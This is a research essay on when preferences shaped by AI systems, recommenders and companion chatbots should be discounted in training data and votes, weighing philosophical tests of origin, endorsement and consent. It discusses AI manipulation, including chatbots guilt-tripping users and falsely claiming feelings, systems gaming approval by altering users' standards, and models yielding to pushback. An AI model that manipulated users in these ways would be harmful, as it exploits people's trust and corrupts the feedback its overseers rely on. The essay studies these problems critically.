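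How much manipulation an auditor finds depends as much on the definition as on the measurement. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covertly steering someone toward an objective hidden from them. By that definition, the version of Gemini told not to deceive manipulated people in every conversation, because it never disclosed its goal. Under a different definition, an auditor could report manipulation in 8.8% of its replies.

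In the jazz listener's case, it is hard to decide what must be hidden for the influence to count as covert. The listener heard the music and could judge it, but may not have known that the service promoted jazz to keep subscribers. Carroll and colleagues note that people may be unaware of how a system makes decisions, how its developers trained it, or even that it is operating, and that nobody has settled which of these makes an influence covert. If not knowing the training objective is enough, nearly everything a recommender does is covert. Asking users whether they noticed the influence is unreliable, because the question can prompt them to answer yes.

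Some objectionable influence is not hidden. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* gives guilt trips as an example. A companion chatbot does this openly when it tells its user how lonely it will be tonight. Susser and colleagues suspect that in such cases the manipulator has usually tried and failed to hide the strategy, and they argue that people can allow for an influence once they know about it. Their argument isn't convincing for the companion user, who may understand exactly what the app is doing and still feel guilty about logging off.

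Objecting to any influence that bypasses reasoning, hidden or not, seems too broad a test. Carroll and colleagues point out that graphic images of the dangers of smoking work on emotion without adding information, yet don't seem clearly manipulative. Tastes are an even bigger problem for this test. People don't reason their way into tastes such as a love of jazz. They usually acquire them through exposure, whether from a friend or a feed, so almost all tastes would fail a test that requires good reasons.

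In the companion user's case, jokes and kind words from a chatbot that openly identifies itself as one aren't deceptive, but claims that it had a childhood or missed the user presumably are. The warm models in Kirk and colleagues' trial combined both kinds of warmth, so the results can't show which kind made participants want more. A growing belief that the chatbot understood them is an unlikely explanation, because participants felt less understood as the weeks passed, and the decline was faster with warmer models. A new trial could compare a warm model that claims to have its own experiences with an equally warm one that doesn't.

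Ammann's account of legitimate value change suits tastes better. *The Value Change Problem (sequence)* argues that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes in people's values nor prevent legitimate ones. Ammann proposes judging legitimacy by how far people direct the change themselves and whether they can slow, stop or redirect it. By this test, the change is clearly legitimate if someone sets out to learn to love jazz, and illegitimate if a cult drugs them into loving it. Ammann considers a listener led to jazz by a recommender an intermediate case, because the listener didn't seek the change and the recommender's company had its own motives, but the listener could have turned the music off.

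Logs can provide some of the evidence for this version of the test. They can show whether a service offered a working control for reducing jazz, whether its recommendations changed when people used it, and whether the companion user repeatedly tried to cut down and came back after a notification. But being able to stop doesn't rule out manipulation. *Autonomy and online manipulation*, a reply to Susser and colleagues, argues that a person can be manipulated and still be fully autonomous, and that whether manipulative technology reduces autonomy is an empirical question.

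### When the options shrink and wants follow

A system can also change what people want by taking options away. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster discussed the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Elster called preferences that adjust in this way adaptive. He meant an adjustment that happens without the person's awareness, and contrasted it with deliberately training oneself to want what is available.

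Suppose the companion chatbot's user stops calling friends, the friends stop calling back, and the user comes to feel that evenings with people were never much fun. The causal test discounts this preference if the chatbot brought it about, and the incentive test discounts it if the company gained. The means test may not discount it, because nobody lied or concealed anything. Carroll and colleagues' account of coercion fits a little better. They suggest that a search engine people depend on could exert coercive power by hiding results to suit its own objectives. But people with adaptive preferences, unlike most coerced people, no longer miss the option they have lost.

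*A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) argues that satisfying an induced preference is not the same as flourishing. The paper holds that it matters whether people have meaningful options, can refuse or leave, and can still revise their aims. Kanwal and Tran cite feminist and critical race scholarship that applies similar reasoning to preferences about work, care and obedience that formed under inequality.

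Yet these preferences may deserve respect. Donald Bruckner's *In Defense of Adaptive Preferences* (2009) argues that many of them are rational to pursue. If someone comes to love swimming after an injury leaves them unable to run, it would be insulting to give that preference less weight because of how it began. When people's options have been wrongly limited, discounting the preferences they formed among the remaining options can wrong them again.

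Elster reasoned that necessity can't have shaped a want if the person is free both to act on it and not to. This suggests that a company that has narrowed someone's options would do better to restore them, wait, and ask again than to discount the person's preference. In the companion user's case, that might mean a few weeks of evenings with friends. Until then, the company should serve the user's current preference, but it shouldn't treat the user's contentment as evidence that removing the options did no harm.

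### Whether a bad origin makes a want bad

The strongest philosophical objection to all three tests is that they commit the genetic fallacy, the mistake of rejecting something because of where it came from. The chemist August Kekulé said that the ring structure of benzene came to him in a daydream of a snake biting its own tail, and the structure was still right. Likewise, jazz is just as worth loving if a company introduced someone to it for profit. According to this objection, if the companion user's wish for conversation is harmful, the harm is a reason to worry about the wish, and its history gives no further reason.

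This is right about the value of what the person wants. But a developer who counts a preference usually treats it as evidence of what the person cares about, and how the preference came about affects how good that evidence is. *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment* (Dale and Saad, 2024) examines a related argument, which uses the evolutionary origins of people's values to challenge the epistemic credentials of those values.

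Let $W$ mean that a person expresses a want, and $C$ that satisfying it would serve something they care about. By Bayes' rule,

$$\frac{P(C \mid W)}{P(\text{not } C \mid W)} = \frac{P(W \mid C)}{P(W \mid \text{not } C)} \times \frac{P(C)}{P(\text{not } C)}.$$

Suppose that a feed leads 30% of the listeners whom jazz suits to love it, and 5% of the rest. A love of jazz is then six times as likely in someone whom jazz suits, so it is good evidence that jazz suits them, even though the feed caused it. Now suppose that a companion chatbot brings back 30% of its users every night, whether or not the conversations serve anything they care about. Return visits are then equally likely in both cases, so they carry no information about whether the conversations serve the user. The means of influence therefore matter, because deception and guilt can work on people almost regardless of what they care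 about, whereas correcting the patient's false belief made the patient's choice a better guide to what they care about.

To use this formula, a company would need another measure of what people care about, such as how much they enjoy the conversations or what they choose elsewhere. The argument also stops applying when a preference becomes one of the things a person cares about most, as jazz may for the listener after ten years of concerts. Their love of jazz is then no longer evidence of some deeper concern, so its doubtful beginning is no reason to trust it less.

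How a preference came about can still affect who may benefit from it. In 1889, New York's highest court refused to let a man inherit from the grandfather he had poisoned, although the will was valid. The court could decide who might profit without finding fault with the grandfather's wishes. Similarly, a company that used guilt to keep the companion user subscribed shouldn't count that user's return visits as approval or train its next model to produce more of them. The user's friends and doctor did nothing wrong, so they should still take the wish seriously when they ask what the user wants. The clinic also did nothing wrong, so it may count the corrected patient's new preference in full, even though it profits from the treatment.

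## Testing whether the person would endorse the preference

An endorsement test relies on the judgment of the person whose preference is in question, whereas an auditor can apply the causal, incentive and means tests without consulting that person. To endorse a preference is to approve, on reflection, of having it or of how one came to have it, and a person can approve of one without the other. The jazz listener might be glad to love jazz but resent that a company planned this to sell subscriptions.

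### Whether the want survives the facts

In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Richard Brandt proposed that a desire is rational if it would survive, or arise from, "cognitive psychotherapy", in which a person repeatedly considers the relevant facts, as vividly as possible and at a suitable time. Sennett explains in *Brandt's Search for Rational Desires* that Brandt borrowed the idea from therapies that change behavior partly by confronting people with facts, and kept only the facts and logic. The process excludes prestige, evaluative language, rewards, punishments and artificially induced feelings, because these could introduce someone else's values. An AI assistant would therefore be the wrong guide through this process for a desire it had shaped, since its warmth is a kind of reward and some users defer to it.

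Brandt expected four kinds of desire to fail this test. Piper, in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*, summarizes them as desires that rest on false beliefs, come from misleading advertising or cultural bias instead of experience, generalize from an atypical example (as when one bite makes someone fear all dogs), or result from severe deprivation early in life. On Piper's reading, a desire has to survive reflection on its origins. If an AI system produced the desire, the relevant facts include the system's role and who gained from it.

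The corrected patient's preference passes because facts produced it. Learning that the clinic earns money from the treatment might send the patient to a second doctor, but the preference should survive that if the evidence is sound. The conspiracy user's preference probably fails, since most people would lose interest in the videos once they saw that the evidence was invented. The jazz listener's preference probably passes, because learning why a service played a record doesn't change how the record sounds.

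The companion user is a harder case. Suppose that every night for a month, this user faces the facts that their enjoyment is falling and that the maker designed the warmth to keep them paying, and their want doesn't weaken. The want is then rational by Brandt's definition. Brandt accepted this result for desires learned so firmly in childhood that nothing extinguishes them. Sennett calls it a serious mistake, because it would make an alcoholic's desire to drink rational even after they had lost their family and job through drinking.

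Brandt's test can find wants that depend on mistakes, but it can't distinguish a deep attachment from a compulsion. Sennett suggests a third category, neither rational nor irrational, for wants that facts neither weaken nor strengthen. A developer who adopted it would not discount a want merely because it survived exposure to the facts, but would not treat its survival as endorsement either. Piper doubts that reflecting on their origins would extinguish many desires. For example, people who crave wealth because they grew up poor may look back on their poverty and congratulate themselves instead of losing the craving.

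### Whether the person would disown it

The philosopher John Christman bases his test on how people would feel about a desire or other trait if they knew how it had developed. In *Autonomy, Self-Knowledge, and Liberal Legitimacy*, he imagines a woman who discovers that she is devoted to revolutionary activities only because she was once kidnapped and tortured, a memory she had suppressed. If this discovery would make her disown her devotion, she isn't autonomous with respect to it.

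In Christman's account, people who are alienated from a trait feel bad about it, experience it as an external constraint, and want to reject it and resist its effects, so mild regret is not enough. An autonomous person must also be able to change such traits, so an addict who hates a craving but can't change it is not autonomous. A companion app user who hated feeling drawn to the app would fail this test even if that desire had passed Brandt's.

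Mele (1993), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, quotes an earlier version of Christman's test, from 1991, which depended on whether the person had resisted the development of the desire, or would have resisted if they had paid attention to it. Christman later amended the test because people can think their upbringing was too strict and still accept how they turned out. For example, a jazz listener might be happy with their taste even though they would have switched off the recommendations that shaped it on learning their purpose. The 1991 version discounts that taste, but the later version keeps it.

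Quante (2012), in *Autonomous by default*, examines a fuller definition that Christman published in 2009. It applies to a person's "basic organizing values and commitments," so a developer who uses it for a taste in music is stretching the definition. Quante objects that Christman switches between alienation and deep alienation. If only deep alienation counts, the test is too weak, and if milder forms count, it is nearly as strict as requiring wholehearted approval, which Christman wanted to avoid. A user of an AI companion who is slightly embarrassed by the nightly habit but doesn't want to end it would pass the weak version and might fail the strict one. A developer could avoid choosing between the two versions by applying a larger discount when someone wants more strongly to be rid of the preference.

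### Consent before the change, after it, or both

Christman's test concerns whether a preference fits the person who has it, while consent concerns whether that person had a say in the change. The philosopher David Enoch treats these as separate values within autonomy, which he calls nonalienation and sovereignty. The jazz listener had no say in coming to love jazz but doesn't feel alienated from that love.

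The simplest form of consent is the kind a person gives before their preferences change. People can agree to a process without knowing how it will change them, as the corrected patient would have if they had agreed to look at the clinic's evidence. The companion user agreed to talk to a chatbot, but not to want more conversations while enjoying them less. The jazz listener and the conspiracy user accepted recommendations when they signed up, but nobody told them about the changes that followed.

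A person can also consent to something after it has happened. The philosopher Gerald Dworkin suggested that parents may restrict a child partly because the child will come to welcome it. Chwang (2009), in *A Defense of Subsequent Consent*, defends a broader version of this idea but distinguishes consent from gratitude. Someone who consents doesn't mind what was done, in the sense that they give up any claim to compensation. Suppose a prankster throws your bag into a river, not knowing that a poisonous scorpion has just crawled inside. You can be glad the bag is gone and still demand a new one. So a company can't treat users' pleasure in a new taste as consent to its having created that taste. It would have to tell them what it did and ask whether they mind.

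The jazz listener may well not mind that the system shaped their preference. The conspiracy user doesn't mind while they believe the evidence, but they would probably object if they knew it was invented. Later consent is therefore worth little unless the person has accurate information. Accepting it anyway would repeat the flaw of the final-reward objective, which lets a system earn a person's approval by changing them into someone who approves.

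Requiring consent from both the person's earlier and later selves blocks the conspiracy user's change and allows the corrected patient's. It also blocks the jazz listener's change, but only because nobody asked in advance. A music service could fix this by asking at sign-up whether it may promote unfamiliar genres and explaining why, then asking later whether the listener minds the result.

Even consent both before and after a change in someone's preferences may not be enough to justify it. *Can Consent Be Irrevocable?* (Sun, 2025) discusses a woman who told her boyfriend to push her off a cliff on a rope swing if she lost her nerve. At the edge she insisted that she didn't want him to, but he pushed her anyway, and afterward she was glad. Sun argues that he wronged her, because people must always be able to revoke consent to what others do to their bodies. The argument covers only bodies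 and serious wrongs, but a similar rule seems reasonable for changes in what people want. Users should be able to make an app stop promoting something, whatever they agreed to at sign-up.

*Precedent Autonomy and Subsequent Consent* suggests that when someone's earlier and later wishes conflict, others can often look to the person's preference about which to satisfy. A subscriber to a music service might say that if they ever come to love jazz, the service should play it. This works only if the system hasn't also shaped that preference.

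### When the system has also shaped the judge

In the Greek myth, Odysseus has his crew tie him to the mast so the Sirens' song can't lure him to his death. Sun describes a variation by the philosopher Tom Dougherty, in which "Subtle Sirens" leave their listeners calm and rational but permanently change their preferences. This Odysseus gives up his old goals and asks the crew to untie him so he can spend his life listening. Dougherty concludes that the crew must obey, because otherwise they would be holding a rational person against his will.

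That may be the right way for the crew to treat him, but his request is poor evidence that the song did him any good. He might keep his new desire even if he knew every fact about the Sirens, feel no alienation from it, and consent afterward. Only a test that requires advance consent would detect the change.

Approval, like return visits to a chatbot, is not evidence that a change served the person if it is equally likely when the change did not. A system can alter people's standards until they would sincerely approve either way. Training on reflective approval would reward a system for altering those standards, which may be easier than serving people better.

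The limit on regret that Kanwal and Tran propose has this weakness. They measure how dissatisfied a person would be with the whole course of events $\tau$, judged by the preferences $\theta_T$ that the person has at the end, and require

$$D_{\text{refl}}(\tau;\, \theta_T) \leq \varepsilon_{\text{refl}}.$$

A system can meet this limit by improving $\tau$ or by changing $\theta_T$ until the person no longer objects. Kanwal and Tran's separate limits on influence and false beliefs restrict the second method but don't rule it out. They mention that a developer could require endorsement over a period instead of at one moment. That would detect wavering approval, but not a lasting change in the person's standards.

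Christman anticipates the problem and rules out reflection under distorting influences that guarantee a particular verdict. His examples include drugs, intimidation, and an education that leaves people few chances to raise questions. But a feed or a chatbot can make a verdict more likely without guaranteeing it. Outside influences also shape everyone's standards, so the developer has to decide which ones count as distorting. Leaving that decision to the person whose preference is being tested raises the problem again, and listing unacceptable influences brings back the means test. An endorsement test therefore can't fully replace a test of how the preference came about.

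Philosophers face a similar problem with consent in unjust societies. *Consent and the Formation of Preferences* (Blog of the APA, 2026) describes people who develop the altruistic preferences their society demands because they might slip up and suffer for it if they only pretended. It argues that consent based on such preferences is not fully effective. Enoch suggests that people may have formed these preferences for the wrong kind of reason. If a user comes to want long conversations with an AI companion because logging off makes them feel guilty, the guilt gives them a reason to develop that preference but doesn't make the conversations any better.

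### How well people know their own preferences

People may not reliably report what they prefer, even when no system has shaped their standards. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested for choice blindness, which is people's failure to notice that someone has switched their choice. Fifty people recruited online each picked the better AI response from each of 20 pairs. After half of these choices, Wu showed them one response on a new page, labeled as their pick, and asked for their reasons. Four times per person, the response shown was actually the one they had rejected.

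Participants failed to report 91% of these 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 missed all four. The evidence from their written reasons is more mixed.

| What the person wrote after a swap | Share of swaps |
|---|---|
| An objection that this was not the response they picked | 9.0% |
| Reasons that matched the response they had really picked | 34.5% |
| Reasons that matched the swapped-in response | 21.0% |
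| Praise too vague to match either | 35.5% |

Only about a fifth of the answers clearly defended the substitute, and about a third seemed to draw on a memory of the real choice. Some people may also have noticed the swaps and said nothing, since 40% of participants showed some awareness of them, often only in a questionnaire at the end. So the 91% doesn't mean that people adopted nine in ten of the false preferences. Participants were also judging unfamiliar text in which they had no stake. According to Wu, people in an earlier study of moral attitudes noticed between a third and a half of the changes as they happened.

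The study shows that people's explanations of a preference are weak evidence that they ever had it. It doesn't test whether they would disown a long-standing preference after learning how it developed. An older experiment that Wu describes comes closer, because it concerned the causes of a preference. People chose among four identical pairs of stockings and favored the rightmost pair over the leftmost by almost four to one. None mentioned its position, and they cited differences that didn't exist. Anyone running Christman's test should therefore tell people how their preference developed instead of asking them to work it out.

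Reflection can also lead people to reject wants that are truly their own. In Christman's example, Thomas Hardy's character Jude loves his cousin Sue, but he reflects on his marriage and religious upbringing and convinces himself that he feels only friendship. Similarly, someone who uses an AI companion and feels ashamed of talking to a machine might reject their desire for conversations that were doing them good.

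Christman accepts much of the evidence that people misunderstand their own motives, but he argues that citizens have the authority to speak for themselves in politics because others owe them respect, even when they describe their motives inaccurately. This is a good reason not to silence people whose preferences a system has shaped. It is less helpful to a developer who uses a person's approval as evidence that a product served them, because the approval has to be accurate to count as evidence.

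### Four ways to protect the reflection

A company could make an endorsement test more reliable by having people reflect on the preference after a delay and away from the system, with independent information and a record of their earlier reasons.

A person who reflects while away from the system is free of the prompts and small rewards that Brandt wanted to exclude. The companion user would consider the question without notifications or a chatbot that sounds hurt. But time away doesn't undo changes that have already happened. Answers from the first few days may also be misleading, because a user who has just stopped may report mainly sadness that the conversations are over.

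A delay lets that sadness fade, along with passing moods and short-lived shifts in values like the one Rahman and colleagues found, but it also lets memories fade. Chwang discusses the objection that people remember past suffering as better than it was, and replies that they can be just as unrealistic about the future when they consent in advance. The company should therefore collect ratings along the way, so that people don't have to rely on memory. A delay would not help against the Subtle Sirens, because their effect is permanent.

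Independent information would help the conspiracy user most. Someone other than the platform could explain which evidence was invented and how the recommendations led from one video to the next. This may fail if the user also learned from the videos to distrust outsiders, and it can't correct a taste that doesn't depend on a factual mistake. An AI model may not be a good source of independent judgment. When Wu told 13 language models that the response they had rejected was much better and that they should reconsider, the typical model switched to it about 91% of the time.

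The last safeguard is to have people write down, before they start, what they want from the system and what would make them stop. The company should not be able to edit this record. An accurate record would expose substitutions like Wu's and make it harder for people to revise their memory of what they wanted without noticing. It can also support a change. If the corrected patient had written that they refused treatment because they wanted children, the record would show that the new preference serves the old goal. But the record can't cover changes nobody foresaw, such as a new love of jazz, and treating it as binding would lock people into their earlier preferences.

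Even together, the four safeguards would not correct for a judge whose standards had changed permanently. Sennett points out that Brandt never compares one person's response to the facts with other people's, and such a comparison could serve as a further check. Researchers could show the full history of a preference change to people who began with similar values but never used the system. If users approved of the change and the others didn't, either the users had learned something from experience or the system had altered their standards. The company couldn't tell which from the disagreement alone, but it would know which changes to investigate.

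### All the tests on the four cases

The table combines the endorsement tests with the three origin tests. The consent rows assume that the patient agreed to look at the evidence and that the music service never asked about promoting jazz.

| Test | Jazz listener | Conspiracy user | Companion user | Corrected patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | Discount | Discount | Depends on the comparison | Discount |
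| Incentive | Discount | Keep | Discount | Discount |
| Means | Probably keep | Discount | Discount in part | Keep |
| Brandt's | Probably keep | Probably discount | Keep if the want resists the facts | Keep |
| Christman's | Probably keep | Probably discount | Discount if the user wants to be rid of it | Keep |
| Advance consent | Discount | Discount | Discount in part | Keep |
| Later consent | Keep | Keep if uninformed, probably discount if informed | Depends on whether the user minds | Keep |
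| Consent from both | Discount | Discount | Discount at least in part | Keep |

For the corrected patient, only the causal and incentive tests call for a discount. For the conspiracy user, every test does except the incentive test and uninformed later consent. An auditor can settle both disagreements among the tests mainly by checking whether what the person was shown was true, without deciding whether the treatment or the videos are good for anyone.

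The jazz listener's case differs because nobody lied and the listener is content. The tests differ on whether it matters that the service profited and never asked the listener. Suppose the service had used the same methods to give the listener a love of online slot machines, and the listener, knowing the full history and the odds, was equally content a year later. Every verdict in the jazz column could also apply to slot machines. Anyone who would keep the taste for jazz but discount the taste for slot machines relies on a judgment about gambling, not about origin or endorsement.

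The companion user's case also needs a judgment of this kind, at least if the user is uneasy about the habit but doesn't want to end it. Many people would count the wish for nightly conversations in full if the user were housebound and had few visitors, but discount it if the user were a teenager who had stopped seeing friends. Both users could have the same history with the app and answer every question about it the same way. The difference is what the conversations add to each life and what they displace. A company that earns money from every extra month of use has a poor claim to judge this.

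## Applying the discount to training data and votes

In an invented example, a company lets its users vote on whether its assistant should be companion-like (option A) or reserved (option B). After 1,000 users talk to a companion-like version for three months, 600 of them vote for A and 400 for B. In a randomly chosen holdout group that the company kept away from the assistant, 45% choose A. So without the exposure, about 450 of the 1,000 users would have chosen A and 550 B.

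If the assistant moved people only toward A, it created 150 of the A votes. The result depends on what the company does with those 150 votes.

| Treatment of the 150 votes | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as cast | 600 | 400 |
| Count each at half weight | 525 | 400 |
| Drop them | 450 | 400 |
| Return them to B | 450 | 550 |
| Keep 50 that pass an origin test, drop the other 100 | 500 | 400 |
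| Keep 50 that pass, return the other 100 to B | 500 | 500 |

The 50 votes that pass might come from users who got to know the assistant and liked it, and the other 100 from users who responded to its false claims that it had missed them.

B can't win under any discount that gives each of the 150 votes a weight $w$ from 0 to 1, because A still gets $450 + 150w$, which is more than B's 400. B wins only if the company moves more than 100 of those votes from A to B, which means counting people as supporters of the option they voted against. Dropping a vote narrows A's lead by one and moving it narrows the lead by two, so moving a vote has the same effect on the lead as giving it a weight of −1.

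In training, the discount becomes a weight $w_i$ on each recorded comparison. The developer fits the reward model by maximizing

$$\sum_i w_i \ln \sigma\big(u(c_i) - u(r_i)\big),$$

where $c_i$ is the response that person $i$ chose and $r_i$ is the one they rejected. With only two options, the best-fitting lead of A over B is the logarithm of A's total weight divided by B's. That gives A a lead of 0.41 if the votes count as cast and 0.12 if the company drops the 150. If the company relabels them as votes for B, B leads by 0.20. Training to raise this reward therefore pushes the assistant toward A in the first two cases and toward B in the third.

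### A total without names

The holdout group shows the net number of votes the assistant changed, but not which users changed their votes or whether every change was toward A. Some users may have found the companion-like version cloying and switched to B, as some participants in the trial by Kirk and colleagues found the warmest model off-putting. If $y$ users switched to B because of the exposure, the 1,000 users divide as follows.

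| | Would have chosen A anyway | Would have chosen B otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Voted A | $450 - y$ | $150 + y$ |
| Voted B | $y$ | $400 - y$ |

No group can have fewer than zero people, so $y$ lies between 0 and 400. The number of A votes that the assistant created, $150 + y$, therefore lies between 150 and 550. If it is 550, only 50 of the 1,000 people voted as they would have without the assistant. That is hard to believe, but it is consistent with the totals.

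Two of the results don't depend on $y$. If the company drops every vote that the assistant created, on both sides, it keeps $450 - y$ votes for A and $400 - y$ for B, so A wins by 50. If it returns every changed vote to where it would have been, B wins 550 to 450. But if it drops only the votes that moved toward A, A has $450 - y$ votes against 400 and loses if $y$ exceeds 50. So a company or critic that looks for influence in only one direction can reverse the result.

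A company that only wants the corrected total for this one question doesn't need to know which voters the assistant moved. It could give every A vote a weight of 0.75, which brings A down to 450. But as with the opinions on X, a uniform discount takes too much weight from people who would have chosen A anyway and too little from those the assistant moved. This is a bigger problem in training data, because each rating belongs to a particular conversation, and under a uniform weight the model still learns the wrong lessons along with the right ones.

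An origin test also seems to require names, but an experiment can estimate how many of the extra votes were due to the deception without them. The company could give a third random group a version that is equally warm but makes no false claims about itself. If 50% of that group chose A, about 50 of the 150 extra votes would have appeared without the deception, though the company still couldn't identify which 50.

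These calculations assume that the holdout figure is exact. With a holdout group of 1,000, random variation could put the true baseline about 44 votes above or below 450, so B would still have a majority after restoration, though possibly a tiny one. With a holdout group of 200, the margin grows to about 76 votes, and either option could have the majority after restoration.

### Dropping, down-weighting, restoring or asking again

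If the company drops the 150 votes, A still wins an election it would have lost. Those 150 people would have voted for B, so once the assistant has converted them, B has lost their votes whether or not the company counts them for A. A company that expected auditors to drop influenced votes would therefore still have a reason to convert its opponents. Down-weighting the votes also fails to undo the influence on the result, though it makes sense when the company is unsure whether a particular preference reflects what someone cares about.

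Restoring the baseline does undo it, but also discards everything users learned in three months with the assistant, including anything true, and may give them an assistant that most of them no longer want. Keeping the votes that pass an origin test and returning the rest is fairer, but it requires the most information and, in this example, ends in a tie.

The company could instead switch everyone to a neutral version for some weeks, tell them how and why it designed the warm one, and then hold a new vote. It would count every vote in full, so it wouldn't have to calculate what anyone would have wanted. But a new vote takes time, fewer people may take part, and the result would still reflect any lasting change in what people want.

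The company also has to ask everyone, including the people who voted for B. Suppose a fifth of people, the top of the range Keswani and colleagues found for kidney choices, give a different answer the second time for no good reason. If the company asks only the 600 A voters, 120 of them switch and B wins by 520 to 480, although nobody's preference has changed. If it asks everyone, 80 B voters also switch to A, and A wins by 560 to 440.

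Asking again seems the best of the four options here, because the company can delay this choice and later reverse it. Better still, the company could let each user pick a style and hold the vote only on the default. Adjusting the count makes more sense for old training data, because the people who gave the ratings may be impossible to reach.

### Earlier corrections for herding

Rating websites had a similar problem long before AI assistants did. People see the existing score before they add their own, so a high score may reflect quality or the influence of a few early votes. Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013), in *Social Influence Bias*, separated the two effects by experiment. According to MIT News, they randomly altered the ratings of 101,281 comments over five months on a news site similar to Reddit. A positive alteration made further positive ratings 32% more likely and raised final ratings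 by 25% on average. After a negative alteration, users tended to correct the score.

The asymmetry suggests that influence may not work equally well in both directions. Like the holdout group in the vote, the experiment gives only an average, so a website couldn't use it to correct any particular comment's score.

In 2014, researchers tried to correct individual ratings on the California Report Card, a website meant to encourage political engagement. Users gave a rating, saw the average, and could then rate again. Using a dataset of 9,390 ratings, the researchers found that second ratings had moved toward the average, and they fitted a curve to predict what a person's uninfluenced rating would be. Because this design records the same person's ratings before and after exposure, it can show whose ratings changed, which a holdout group can't. The cause is also fairly clear when a rating changes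 within seconds of the user seeing the average. Over three months with an assistant, though, some users would have changed their minds anyway, so the company would need both a record from before the exposure and a holdout group.

Other corrections don't need a record from before the influence began. *Quantifying herding effects in crowd wisdom* (2014) fits a model of how ratings grow over time and uses it to separate social influence from an item's inherent value. *Deconvolving Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Sinha, Gleich and Ramani, 2017) sets out assumptions under which an analyst can work backward from a site's present ratings to those from before its recommendations had any influence. *De-biasing user preference ratings in recommender systems* explores two ways to remove the anchoring effect of displayed predictions from users' ratings.

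These methods all assume that the user has a true rating that differs from the influenced one. That is reasonable for an anchored film rating. But a user who now wants a companion-like assistant may have no other current preference to recover. The correction would then recover what the user used to want, and the company would still need a reason to go by that earlier preference.

### Filtering out inconsistent annotators

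AI developers already discount some people's answers because the answers look unreliable, rather than because an AI system shaped them. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that many of the ratings used to train assistants express no real preference. In one dataset, an annotator (a person paid or recruited to rate AI output) rated the same friendly reply to a greeting 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. In another, someone rated a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor 100 for harmfulness and gave the same request, worded differently, a 0.

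They propose that developers sort inconsistent answers by cause before deciding what to do with them:

- If the person had no preference at all, the developer should exclude the answer or give it less weight.
- If the person put a preference together on the spot, the developer should improve the question and treat the answer with caution.
- If the question or the interface caused confusion, the developer should fix it or screen the annotators.
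- If the preference is genuine, the developer should train on it, and should represent disagreement with other people instead of averaging it away.

They sorted 44 cases in which one person had given clearly different scores to the same exchange. Of these, 25 fell into the first group, 14 into the second, four into the third and one into the last. The sample is small and the sorting relied on judgment, but the split suggests that a single discount for all inconsistent answers would be too crude.

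Ghafouri and colleagues then tested how filtering would affect judgments of harm. They split annotators at the median inconsistency. The more consistent half rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful on a 100-point scale, and removing the highly inconsistent annotators flipped the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. A developer might adopt such a filter purely for data quality, and the resulting assistant would be stricter even though nobody had voted for that.

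It is unclear whether the stricter ratings are also more accurate. Part of the pattern may come from the scale, since a person who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues found that annotators' demographics, ideology and psychological traits explained almost none of the inconsistency, so the filter doesn't seem to exclude an identifiable group. But they leave open whether filtering or weighting would produce a better reward model.

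A consistency filter would be nearly useless against the 150 votes in the example. Someone the assistant has thoroughly persuaded will give the same answer next week and however the question is worded, and will act on it. Ghafouri and colleagues treat these as signs of a genuine preference. The filter might even raise the share of shaped votes by removing undecided people's votes.

Checking whether annotators agree with one another fails for a related reason. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, consider raters whose judgment shifts under stressful working conditions. If $s$ is a rater's state of mind and $p_s$ is the chance of preferring one response in that state, the reward model learns from the average

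$$\bar p = \mathbb{E}_s[p_s].$$

This average doesn't cancel out a shift that most raters share. The shift also makes those raters agree with each other, and agreement is usually taken as a sign of quality. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk offer this as a hypothesis to test and have no data yet on how common it is. The same arithmetic applies to raters who have all spent months with the same assistant.

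### Telling moral change from noise

A filter can also remove people who are thinking hard. Keswani and colleagues measured how often each of the 404 participants in their kidney study gave their usual answer when the same pair of patients came up again. They also measured how well a simple model of each person's choices in one session agreed with a model of their choices in another. By these measures, 147 people were steady in both their answers and their apparent reasoning, 153 were unsteady in both, and the rest were mixed.

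People who weighed more of the patients' characteristics were less consistent, and those who took longer to answer were slightly less consistent. Someone who always gives the kidney to the patient with more children will be perfectly consistent, while someone who also weighs life expectancy, waiting time and the risk of rejection will sometimes answer the same close case differently. Dropping the unsteady group would remove 38% of the participants and favor simple rules over complicated ones.

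Keeping them also has a drawback. A model trained on each person's own choices mispredicted the unsteady group's choices 16 percentage points more often than the steady group's. In three of four tests, its predictions for the unsteady group also got worse as it moved further from the choices it had trained on. So a developer who treats a person's choices as fixed will serve the unsteady group badly even when no AI has influenced those choices.

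Keswani and colleagues point out that variation in people's choices calls for opposite remedies depending on its cause. The developer should give recent choices more weight if people's values have developed, but should use a training method that tolerates errors if the variation is noise, because extra weight on recent choices would then fit the model to the latest errors. To choose between these remedies, the developer needs to know people's reasons as well as their choices, and they suggest showing some participants where their answers conflict. A participant might say that the second answer was a mistake, or that reading so many cases had changed their mind about alcohol and transplants.

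The same question would help with the assistant vote. If a user says "I hadn't realized how much I'd use it at night," others can assess that reason, but a user who can't say why they switched gives the company little to evaluate. People's explanations are unreliable, as Wu's experiment with swapped choices showed, so the company should use them to supplement the record of what the assistant told each user.

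### Evidence or a say in the decision

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for a person's feedback. Feedback can extend the designers' judgment to cases they have no time to look at. It can be evidence of facts, including what a community believes or prefers. Or it can carry authority, so that the designers have a reason to follow it because of who gave it, even if they think it is mistaken.

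The annotators' role determines what a developer may do with answers it distrusts. OpenAI's researchers described the annotators for InstructGPT, an early assistant model, as standing in for the researchers' own preferences, and tended to reject applicants who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. That is sensible if the annotators' job is to copy the designers. If their job is to supply evidence, designers may exclude people who lack the relevant knowledge, but excluding people for disagreeing would discard the evidence they were meant to supply. If annotators have authority, it comes from being a random or representative sample of the public, something like what Coyne calls a "mini-legislature." The group loses that authority if the developer removes members whose answers look odd.

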